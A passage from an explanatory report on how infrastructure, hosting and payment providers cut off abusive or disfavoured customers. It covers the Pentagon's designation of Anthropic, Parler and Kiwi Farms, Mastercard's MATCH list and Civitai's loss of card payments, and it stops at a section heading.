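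The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Defense Department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

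On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, a provider that insists on limits the government dislikes risks more than losing one contract. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Providers might respond by writing weaker policies for government customers from the start.

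### Do these disputes undermine cut-offs for abuse?

Truell said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Doubts about a provider's neutrality can also weaken its enforcement of usage policies. When a provider that cuts off a toymaker for endangering children also cites its terms of service to drop a competitor's subsidiary that it does not accuse of breaking them, people have reason to doubt its next announcement. A deployer dropped for real abuse can then claim to be a victim of competition or politics, and another provider may believe it. Hegseth made a similar accusation when he said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations.

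The reply is that a usage policy depends on the provider's freedom to choose its customers. A provider that had to serve everyone until it could prove a violation would often lack the evidence, and would have to keep supplying customers it had good reason to distrust. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act illustrates the problem, since a provider forced to supply its model on the customer's terms has no usage policy for that customer. Buyers have the same freedom to choose. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the government could just not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

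The reply is convincing about the right to refuse, but providers can still use that right in ways that damage trust. They could reduce the damage by keeping commercial decisions visibly separate from enforcement. OpenAI partly did this with Cursor by publishing its reasons, naming the change-of-control clause and giving long notice. Such long notice would be indefensible if an application were harming children. But OpenAI also presented the decision as a matter of compliance with its terms, which blurred the distinction.

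### Keeping several suppliers ready

A deployer can lose its model without doing anything wrong, so it has good reason to prepare a replacement. Windsurf had only five days to adapt a complex coding tool to another model. A deployer is safer if it already sends some traffic to a second provider, as Cursor did. Buying the same model through another host offers less protection, because the host may lack capacity and the developer can restrict access through either one. A founder planning to sell the company should also check the supply contract for a change-of-control clause, particularly if the buyer competes with the provider.

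Defence contractors faced the reverse problem, in which the customer objects to a model that the supplier is willing to provide. Their instructions were also confusing. Hegseth had publicly forbidden them to do any business with Anthropic, but Justice Department lawyers later told the San Francisco court that contractors could use Claude for non-Pentagon work. The lawyers added that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for the military's own systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Switching models for only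 one customer's project would be a cheaper option for contractors able to do so.

These precautions work equally well for a deployer that loses its account for abuse. In the earlier example of displacement, most of the benefit came from users who never returned after a week offline. An application with a tested second supplier might be back within minutes, before its users noticed. If all its users stayed and the new model was no safer, the cut-off would prevent almost no harm.

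## Websites dropped by hosting companies: Parler and Kiwi Farms

Researchers have measured displacement more carefully for websites than for AI applications. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. In late 2022, a series of companies stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment campaigns. Both sites came back, and researchers had enough data to estimate how much activity each cut-off had prevented.

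### What a website needs from other companies

A public website needs a host, whose servers store and run it, and a domain name, which the owner obtains through a registrar. A controversial site also needs protection from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. A teenager can hire such an attack for as little as $10, according to Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) in *No Easy Way Out*. The page Parler put up while it was offline was simple enough to host on a single laptop, but it still needed this protection, according to The New York Times (2021).

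A different company may supply each service, and any of them can withdraw. Kiwi Farms has lost all of those below at some point:

| Service | Companies that withdrew it from Kiwi Farms | What the forum did next |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Hundreds of companies renting out virtual servers, 2014–2019 | Found other hosts; its owner later founded one |
| Domain name | DreamHost in 2021, the ".top" provider in 2022 | Used another registrar or another address |
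| Attack protection | Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall, all in September 2022 | Built its own |
| Long-distance network connections | Zayo, Lumen and others, from October 2022 | Sent its traffic through other networks |

Losing an ordinary host matters little because hundreds of others exist. Only about 15 companies run the largest networks, known as Tier 1, so a refusal from several of them is much harder to get round. Kiwi Farms also has an address on the dark web, which people reach through special software, and only two authorities issue security certificates for such addresses. One of them, the Greek authority Harica, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates, but postponed the decision a day later. A message about how few alternatives existed had persuaded it to wait for the police. Harica had more power over the forum because it was hard to replace, but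 this also made it more reluctant to act.

### Amazon's contract with Parler

Cloud companies attach acceptable use policies to their contracts, much as model providers attach usage policies to theirs. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes the terms Parler accepted from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The terms prohibited "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use, including content that was "otherwise objectionable", and made Parler responsible for what its users posted.

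One clause in the AWS contract gave a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before AWS could terminate. The next clause removed most of that protection by letting AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and any breach gave it that right. AWS could therefore end a contract faster than OpenAI or Anthropic usually can.

An AWS executive swore that the company had a policy "never to discuss matters involving one customer with another customer". The executive was answering Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter, so the statement doesn't cover conversations with rival hosts. AWS had little need to warn those hosts about Parler, because the suspension was international news. At least six other large hosts turned Parler away, according to Competition Policy International's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*. An abusive customer without press coverage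 could probably sign up with another host easily.

Companies that serve the same website do pass complaints along to one another. Cloudflare filters traffic for websites, most of which it doesn't host. Its *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* explains that it forwards abuse complaints to the site's owner and host by default.

### Parler's five weeks offline

Supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. AWS had been sending Parler examples of violent posts for weeks, and on 9 January it announced that it would suspend Parler's account at the end of the next day. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time. Parler went offline during the night of 10 January and reopened to existing users on 15 February.

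It soon found a registrar, Epik, and attack protection from the Russian-owned company DDoS-Guard, but a host for the whole network took longer. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and that Amazon's decision had put off other suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler?*. Parler eventually moved to SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. DDoS-Guard stopped protecting it after reports about some of the Russian company's other customers, as described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Parler is relaunching. Can it succeed without Big Tech?*

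Parler also sued AWS, alleging an antitrust conspiracy, breach of contract and interference with its business. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service. Parler had offered no evidence of an agreement between AWS and Twitter, which AWS did not yet host. It had not denied breaking AWS's acceptable use policy, and had acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. In March Parler dropped the federal case and filed another in state court, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. By then it had been back online for two weeks, so a quick court victory would have helped it only during the outage.

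The new Parler promised to use software and human reviewers to remove threats and incitement. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compares posts from before and after the change using Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity and similar qualities. Every score fell, and users shared fewer links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites but more to other questionable sources. Parler therefore became somewhat less harmful after losing its host, as AI Dungeon and FoloToy's bear did after their disputes with OpenAI. The comparison doesn't cover what former Parler users were writing on other networks.

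### Where Parler's users went

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) measured users' visits to Parler and ten other "fringe" platforms, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan. It used browsing records from 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States, whom the Nielsen Company paid to let it track their devices.

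Total visits to these platforms rose while Parler was offline, but the riot and its aftermath might have caused that. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used the other fringe platforms instead. They estimated the model

$$Y_{it} = \gamma P_t + \lambda T_i + \delta P_t T_i + \epsilon_{it}$$

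where *Y* records whether person *i* visited on day *t*, *P* is 1 after the shutdown, and *T* is 1 for Parler users. The coefficient δ is the effect of the shutdown. It measures how much more the behaviour of Parler users changed than that of the comparison group. Suppose the share of Parler users visiting Gab on a given day rose by 15 percentage points and the comparison group's share rose by 4. The method would attribute the difference, 11 points, to the shutdown.

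| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe platforms together | No significant change | No significant change |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because someone who visited both Parler and Gab on the same day counts only once in the total. With so few Parler users in the sample, the study could have missed a modest fall. It also measured visits rather than harm, and Telegram has many ordinary uses. Still, the result shows how much the displacement formula can miss when users switch to a different service. Parler's users found substitutes during the outage, so even a permanent shutdown might not have reduced their use of fringe platforms much.

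Banning a person may work better than closing a platform. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that influencers received less attention across the internet after they were banned. Bans may work better because an influencer on a large network reaches people who weren't looking for them, and few of those people will follow the influencer to a smaller site. Parler's regular users had already sought out the kind of content it hosted.

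### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms had been running for almost a decade when, on 5 August 2022, one of its members sent police to the home of Clara Sorrenti, a transgender activist in Canada, with a false report of murders. After further harassment, Sorrenti started a campaign on Twitter on 22 August to get Cloudflare to drop the forum.

Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms from attacks on 3 September. The forum moved to DDoS-Guard, which dropped it two days later, and then to DiamWall, which dropped it on 15 September. By 18 September none of its addresses worked, including the one on the dark web. It returned on 27 September and ran steadily for about a month, until the Tier-1 network Zayo blocked it. It came back on 30 October after another week offline.

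Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years. Their data covered its whole history to the end of 2022, with 10.1 million posts by about 59,200 users. They also collected 525,000 Telegram messages from the forum's channels, 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. They used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for visits to the forum's six main addresses. They checked these against 19 million visits to their own servers and found that Similarweb undercounted traffic but captured changes in it well.

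They then compared days before and after 3 September using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the days by activity and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They reported the strength of the difference as Cliff's delta,

$$\delta = \Pr(\text{after} > \text{before}) - \Pr(\text{after} < \text{before})$$

for a randomly chosen pair of days. For daily posts the value was −0.89, so the earlier day was busier in roughly 94% of pairs. This shows that the fall was consistent rather than how large it was. The size comes from the counts. Once the forum was running stably again, its posts, active users and visits were each at about half their earlier level.

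Cloudflare's decision to drop Kiwi Farms initially brought the forum publicity. Searches for it rose sevenfold, and visits briefly increased. During the outages, many members moved to Telegram. On some days, their Telegram messages and any forum posts together outnumbered the posts the forum normally received. They went back when the forum reopened. Activity on Lolcow Farm, a similar forum, barely changed.

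Kiwi Farms lost a larger share of its casual users than of its committed ones. Before the cut-off, 9% of its users had written about 80% of the posts. About half of this core group posted again afterwards, compared with 13% of everyone else. Vu and colleagues write that 87% of casual users left, but their total includes everyone who had posted since 2013, and some of those people had surely stopped years earlier. The core members who stayed posted only slightly less than before. About 1,500 newcomers arrived, and in their first two weeks their posts were two to two and a half times as toxic as usual.

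Kiwi Farms was completely offline for about 15 of the 120 days from 3 September to the end of the year. If half its activity returned (*s* = 0.5) and each post did as much harm as before (*r* = 1), the cut-off prevented about 56% of the harm, by the displacement formula. That is a much better result than Parler's, partly because the two teams measured different things. Vu and colleagues counted activity on one forum and its offshoots. They couldn't track people who left, who may have done the same things elsewhere, and they had no data on the offline harassment that prompted the campaign.

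### Why Kiwi Farms recovered

Vu and colleagues blame the forum's recovery partly on the campaigners' short attention span. Tweets about the forum peaked at almost 900 a day in August and had nearly stopped by late September. "Kiwi Farms is dead, and I am moving on to the next campaign," Sorrenti wrote. But Zayo blocked the forum in October, when few people were still tweeting about it, so fading pressure cannot fully explain the recovery.

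The forum's owner probably mattered more. He had a full copy of its contents and the skill to run it without most of his former suppliers. He built his own defence against attacks, moved the site to a hosting company he had founded, and told users on Telegram where to find it. Nobody arrested him or otherwise stopped him from working on it. He had publicly denounced the crimes that members committed, which made him harder to prosecute. Vu and colleagues doubt that a regulator would do better by taking each supplier to court in turn, because each step could take months, while the companies had acted within hours. The forum had more outages in 2023 and for a time ran mainly on the dark web.

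### Hosts that welcome abusive customers

"Bulletproof" hosts rent out servers and promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests (Martin 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). On 27 October 2026, American authorities announced that they had seized the domain of one of the largest, Virtualine. According to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko 2026), the host had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments researchers tracked during the year.

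The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes Virtualine's "additional protection plan", under which the company would move a customer's servers to "another shell company" and switch them back on if police asked about that customer. Customers could therefore buy provider hopping, which identity checks on cloud customers are meant to make harder. Virtualine claimed to ban child abuse material, but prosecutors say it knowingly hosted a forum selling sexual images of minors, despite complaints from authorities in several countries.

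The seizure took away the website through which Virtualine sold its services, but the Justice Department said on the day of the announcement that Virtualine was still hosting a new site for the same forum. Prosecutors have also charged people behind such hosts. In July 2026, a court in Ohio unsealed charges against three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. That month, the US Treasury also sanctioned a VPN service used by ransomware gangs, two months after European police took down its equipment (SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026)).

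These cases are too recent to show a lasting effect, but they target the supplier that accepts the customers everyone else rejects. Another refusal by Amazon or Cloudflare would not affect that supplier.

### Should infrastructure companies judge content?

Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the message board 8chan in 2019, then concluded that it should not have the power to drop customers of its security services. On 31 August 2022, during the campaign against Kiwi Farms, it compared withdrawing protection from an offensive site to a fire department refusing to save the homes of immoral people. It called this "a dangerous precedent" for a company that provided security services to more than 20% of the web. It added that after the two earlier terminations, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked it to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's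 own justifications (Initial Charge's *Tag Archive for ‘Alissa Starzak’*).

Three days later Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an "immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the decision dangerous and said he was not comfortable with it (Associated Press, 2022). He denied that the campaign had forced the change and pointed to threats that had escalated over the previous 48 hours, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Cloudflare had contacted the police but thought they were moving too slowly. The company has since returned to something close to its earlier position. Its *Our approach to abuse* distinguishes infrastructure from social networks and search engines, which select and present content.

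The fire department comparison is flawed because a fire department has a public duty to protect everyone, whereas Cloudflare is a private company with terms of service. Vu and colleagues regard its right to drop a customer as a matter of contract. Continuing to serve a site has consequences too. In *Too big to care?* (2024), Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, criticises Cloudflare's attitude to abuse and urges it to review its policies.

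Cloudflare's stronger argument is practical. It can only withdraw its protection from a whole domain or subdomain, not remove a single post from a customer's site, and doing so punishes every user for what some of them wrote. Vu and colleagues partly share this concern. They think taking down a whole community for one member's crime would rarely be proportionate, and they want a judge or another neutral person to decide what is illegal.

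Leaving the decision to governments is also dangerous. Kimberly Prost, a judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, credit card and email because of American sanctions (Whittaker, 2026, *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*). In October 2026 Dutch police seized a server from the Italian internet provider Autistici/Inventati at the request of American authorities (CircleID, *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*). A rule that companies should act only on official orders would not have protected Prost. Cloudflare's exception for immediate threats to life is defensible because people can die while a company waits, but it gives little guidance on the many cases that are harmful but not urgent.

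### From websites to AI applications

The objection to judging content is weaker for a model provider than for Cloudflare. The provider's own model writes the answers, so the provider is more responsible for them than Cloudflare is for the content it passes on from other people. The provider also has more precise control, because it can refuse a single request and leave the rest of the application running.

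An application that runs an open-weight model itself is in a similar position to Kiwi Farms. Its owner has a complete copy but still needs a host, a domain name and perhaps attack protection. A host can drop such an application, as OctoML did, but the application may quickly find another, as Civitai did. Language models need more expensive hardware than a forum does, so an application with a large audience has fewer hosts to choose from. A small model that runs on the user's own computer needs no host once the user has downloaded it.

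Hosts are also less likely to learn of the abuse. Anyone could read Kiwi Farms and send its worst posts to Cloudflare, but conversations with a chatbot are private, and a company renting out servers doesn't normally read them. The host may hear of a problem only if a user complains or somebody tests the application, as PIRG did with FoloToy's bear.

The drop of about half at Kiwi Farms is a poor guide to how many users an AI application would lose. A forum becomes less interesting when half its members leave, and others may then leave too, but a chatbot works just as well for the people who remain. Parler is a better comparison for a companion chatbot with many similar rivals, because Parler's users didn't wait for it to return. If a provider cut off only one such chatbot, its users could switch to another the same evening.

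## Merchants dropped by card networks: the shared list of terminated accounts

A website that loses its host can usually choose among hundreds of others. An online shop that can no longer take cards has fewer options, because Visa and Mastercard carry most card purchases in Western countries. Mastercard also requires banks to report certain dropped merchants to a shared list, and to check that list before accepting a new merchant.

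### How a card payment reaches a shop

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the five parties to a card payment. The shopper has a card from an issuing bank. The shop has an account with an acquiring bank, or acquirer, which collects its card payments. The card network connects the two banks.

When a shopper enters a card number on a website, the shop sends the number and the price to its acquirer, which passes a request through the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank considers the shopper's balance, the size of the purchase and the shop's line of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside, and the acquirer tells the shop to go ahead. The money moves between the banks later, often within a day.

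A shop has to connect to Visa or Mastercard through an acquirer that belongs to the network, or through an intermediary that works with one. Payment facilitators such as Stripe are intermediaries that sign up many small shops and process their sales through acquirers.

Acquirers have a financial reason to be selective. A shopper who disputes a purchase can have it reversed (a chargeback), and if the shop has disappeared, its acquirer bears the loss. Acquirers therefore charge risky merchants more. In 2012 a low-risk shop might have paid less than 2% of its sales, and a high-risk online seller 10% or more. Acquirers also commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later losses.

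### The MATCH list

Mastercard's list is MATCH, or Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires an acquirer to list a merchant if one of eleven reasons applies when either side ends their agreement. A merchant therefore can't avoid a listing by leaving first. The acquirer has five calendar days to add the merchant, counted from its decision to terminate, the merchant's notice, or the date it learns of the problem, whichever applies.

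| Code | Reason | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Account data compromise | Someone obtained card data in a breach and used it for fraud |
| 03 | Transaction laundering | The merchant submitted sales that its agreement did not cover |
| 04 | Excessive chargebacks | More than 1.5% of Mastercard sales, and at least $5,000, over three months |
| 05 | Excessive fraud | At least 8% of sales by value over three months, with minimums for number and amount |
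| 06 | Coercion | Force or threats against a cardholder or their family |
| 08 | Questionable Merchant Audit Program | The merchant met the criteria of this Mastercard fraud programme |
| 09 | Insolvency | The merchant cannot pay its debts, or probably soon won't be able to |
| 10 | Violation of standards | The merchant broke Mastercard's rules on card sales |
| 12 | Data security | The merchant failed to meet the card industry's security standard |
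| 13 | Illegal transactions | The merchant took part in illegal sales |
| 14 | Identity theft | Someone used the merchant's or owner's identity to open the account |

Some of these reasons involve no dishonesty by the merchant. A shop can be listed because it went bankrupt or suffered a data breach, and a victim of identity theft can be listed under code 14. Mastercard warns acquirers that the victim may not know about the account.

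An acquirer can record up to five principal owners, meaning people who own, control or have rights to the business or its account. Their details can include home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth and national identity numbers. The system reports a possible match if just one of several items matches, such as a phone number or a full name. It also checks for similar-sounding names, such as Lee and Leigh, and for likely typing errors.

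Every Mastercard acquirer must check the list before it lets a new merchant take payments, including one that comes through a payment facilitator. Mastercard can charge an acquirer up to $5,000 each time it skips a check. If an acquirer has broader failures in screening merchants and doesn't correct them within a 30-day grace period, the penalty can reach $100,000 for every further 30 days they go uncorrected, up to $500,000 in a year. An acquirer can also face a penalty for failing to list a merchant.

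A merchant may apply to a new acquirer before its old one has listed it. According to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*, the technical guide to the current version, the system keeps each check on record for a year and emails the new acquirer if a matching listing appears. The guide also announces a fraud risk score for new merchants, due to launch on 15 October 2026. The score could raise concerns about a business that no acquirer has listed.

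The rules explicitly allow an acquirer to accept a listed merchant. But payments consultant Ken Musante writes in The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* that many acquirers refuse every listed merchant, whatever the reason for the listing. Merchants that do find an acquirer pay much more.

The system deletes a listing after five years. Mastercard may remove it earlier if the acquirer reports that it listed the merchant by mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has since met the standard. A merchant correctly listed for chargebacks stays listed for the full five years, even if it has since fixed the problem.

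A merchant that disputes its listing must apply to the acquirer that listed it. The acquirer has 30 days to answer a request for removal and seven days to answer questions about the listing, and it must disclose the reason code. Musante calls the duty to reply overdue, because acquirers previously had none and many payment facilitators routinely ignored merchants' questions.

### From termination to a refused application

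Suppose Maria Lee sells diet pills online through a company called Easy Slim. Over three months, it makes 6,000 Mastercard sales, and customers reverse 120 of them, worth $7,200. The chargeback rate is 2%, so Easy Slim exceeds both thresholds for code 04. Its acquirer decides on 3 March to close the account and must list Easy Slim by 8 March. The acquirer includes Lee's details as the owner.

In May, Lee sets up a new company with a different name, address and website, and applies to a second acquirer. That acquirer must verify who owns the company and check the owner against MATCH. The company's details produce no match, but Lee's Social Security number does. The acquirer confirms that she is the same person and sees the reason code. It could accept her and hold back part of her revenue, but it turns her down because its policy is to refuse listed merchants. Other acquirers will find the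 same listing for the next five years.

If Lee had applied to the second acquirer on 4 March, before the listing, the check might have found nothing, but the acquirer would have received an alert a few days later. She could also ask a friend with no connection to Easy Slim to pose as the owner. That might get past the check, but the friend would have to give the acquirer real personal details and would risk a five-year listing too.

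Merchants may learn that they are listed only when a new acquirer turns them away. Redo's *How to get off the MATCH list*, a guide for online sellers, describes a man whose acquirer had terminated him for chargebacks the previous autumn and who had not been told he was on MATCH.

### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence that payments are a weak point for abusive businesses comes from research on spam email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the service that spam-advertised shops would find hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and focused on shops selling medicines, copies of luxury goods and pirated software. They traced these shops to 45 affiliate programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission on sales.

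The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with specially issued Visa cards. Banks authorised 76, and the card issuer's records showed which acquirer handled each one. The team weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, and assumed that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, as nearly all their purchases suggested. On that basis, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

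Domain names and servers were much easier to replace. A spammer could buy domain names in bulk for less than a dollar each and set up new servers on demand. But the researchers couldn't find a payment company that would open an account for this kind of merchant in less than five days. They kept buying from the main programmes for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

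Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not by itself end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. The original study had shown where the businesses were vulnerable but not what would happen if someone cut off their payments.

### What happened when accounts closed

*Priceless*, by several of the same researchers, examined this. Visa had tightened its rules in 2011, and owners of well-known brands had begun reporting counterfeiters to the card networks. An investigator would buy something from a suspicious shop to identify its acquirer, and the network would then tell the acquirer to deal with the merchant or risk a fine.

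McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 25 medicine programmes and 15 software programmes over about two years. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. They also obtained details of roughly 170 complaints, and in all but a handful, the account named fell out of use within 30 days.

Accounts also closed for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened to a programme's next order after it lost an account with and without a complaint:

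| Next order | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

For medicines, complaints seem mainly to have pushed sellers to other banks. The share of accounts with no further successful orders was no higher among those that drew a complaint than among those that didn't. PharmCash, for example, lost accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened a new account at each, lost those too, and moved to two banks in China. This resembled provider hopping, except that a move could be very expensive. A seller lost sales while it looked for a new bank and often forfeited the money its old bank had held back, which in many cases could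 exceed $1 million.

Complaints hurt software sellers more than medicine sellers. The 38% in the table represents only six accounts, but the software sellers' own messages support the finding. In November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new way to process payments. A member of a Russian-language forum later wrote that all such software programmes had closed, although at least two were still operating. McCoy and colleagues attribute the sellers' difficulties to a software manufacturer that complained about every programme and then pursued each new account. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine business was larger and more profitable.

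Brand owners chose which sellers to report, so those sellers may have differed from the others. Some failed orders may also have come from sellers who suspected the researchers of being investigators. The evidence supports persistent pursuit of merchants' accounts, but neither study measured how much the shared list, MATCH, contributed. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) found that payment pressure could also limit services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee.

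### How the sellers adapted

A complaint depended on a successful test purchase, so sellers tried to stop investigators from buying. Fourteen medicine programmes phoned customers to confirm their orders, and a few asked for a scan of a driving licence, a bank card or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme started asking new customers for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

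Two software sellers dropped the products of the company that had complained but kept selling pirated copies of other brands. Only the owner of an affected brand could complain, so the company no longer had a case against them. Some medicine sellers switched from brand names to generic ones, offering sildenafil citrate instead of Viagra, though American customers might not recognise the generic name.

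Other sellers disguised their business. At the start of the study, close to 90% of medicine sales carried the correct pharmacy code. By the final two months, about 70% carried a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Some sellers tried Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery or Bitcoin, but software sellers apparently had no success with these.

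Many of these workarounds made buying harder. Customers notice a request for identification or an unfamiliar payment method, but they may not notice when a chatbot switches to another provider's model.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai, the image-generation site that found a potential new host within days in 2023, had more trouble replacing its card processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the company said that some payment companies treated generative AI as high risk, especially on sites where users post adult content, and that its users had not caused the cut-off. However, 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual content depicting others without their consent. The processor withdrew on 22 May, a day earlier than planned.

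Civitai had already banned some types of adult content and added restrictions on depicting real people earlier that month to keep the processor, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the processor left anyway. Civitai then removed material depicting real people because specialist payment companies required this to continue talks. It told users that reversing its earlier changes would end any chance of getting card payments back.

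The company had enough money to operate for months. Before the cut-off, it encouraged users to buy annual memberships and large amounts of Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. It also planned to accept cryptocurrency, as well as direct bank transfers from American customers.

In October, Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its site for content without nudity or sex, had become a separate platform with card payments. Adult image generation stayed on the main site and required a different type of Buzz. The cut-off therefore didn't end Civitai's adult business, but payment companies' demands led the company to remove material depicting real people, the change many of the site's victims would have wanted most.

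The pressure also reached Tensor.Art, a Civitai rival with a tool that let people import their models from Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports that Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity content in July 2025. It also switched off the import tool and blamed mandatory requirements from card organisations. When Parler went offline, its users found other platforms that had no reason to turn them away. Moving was harder for Civitai's users because an obvious alternative depended on the same card networks.

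### Steam and itch.io

In the same month, two online shops for computer games also restricted adult content. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, had asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest.

Valve, the owner of Steam, added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, particularly certain kinds of adult content. It removed a large number of games, many with incest themes, and kept taking card payments. PayPal stopped working on Steam in several currencies after its acquiring bank withdrew, so customers using those currencies had to pay another way.

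Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult works from search and browsing while it reviewed them. About a week later it restored the free ones, but it kept paid works hidden while it talked to its existing payment processors and looked for others. It also banned some sexual themes, including rape and incest. Many developers whose work broke no law lost sales during the review.

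Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the payment processors and their banks, not to Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule about protecting its brand. Both accounts could be accurate, because a processor worried about a penalty may restrict more than the network asked for, and the shop cannot directly ask the network what it wants. In its security rules, Mastercard also recommends monitoring merchants to avoid "illegal or brand-damaging" transactions, which can cover lawful goods.

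None of these companies is known to have been on MATCH. The threat of losing card payments was enough to change their rules.

### Mistaken listings

The rules give an acquirer five days to list a merchant but don't require it to hear the merchant's side first. To get off the list, the merchant must persuade the acquirer that dropped it to admit a mistake. The Green Sheet describes removal as rare, expensive and difficult.

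The Green Sheet gives four anonymous examples of listings that acquirers or processors later withdrew. In one, a processor wrongly froze two accounts, then restored them but left the merchant on MATCH. Another merchant was listed for how its name appeared on card statements, although its payment companies had approved the settings. A third was listed although it had fewer chargebacks than the threshold required. The fourth was a well-known business at the centre of a public controversy. Its acquirer listed it for fraud, then admitted it had ended the relationship only to protect its own reputation.

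The examples come from lawyers who handle these disputes, so they don't show how common errors are. The fourth is the most troubling, because an acquirer disliked a lawful customer's publicity and responded with an accusation that every other acquirer could see. Mastercard also forbids acquirers to use or threaten a listing to collect money over minor matters.

An innocent merchant can also resemble a listed one. Two people may share a name, and thousands of companies may use the same registered agent's address, where the agent receives official mail for them. Mastercard requires acquirers to include the suite or box number for such addresses and to confirm that a match is relevant. But an acquirer that can easily find other customers may reject the application rather than investigate the match.

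### The argument over fair banking

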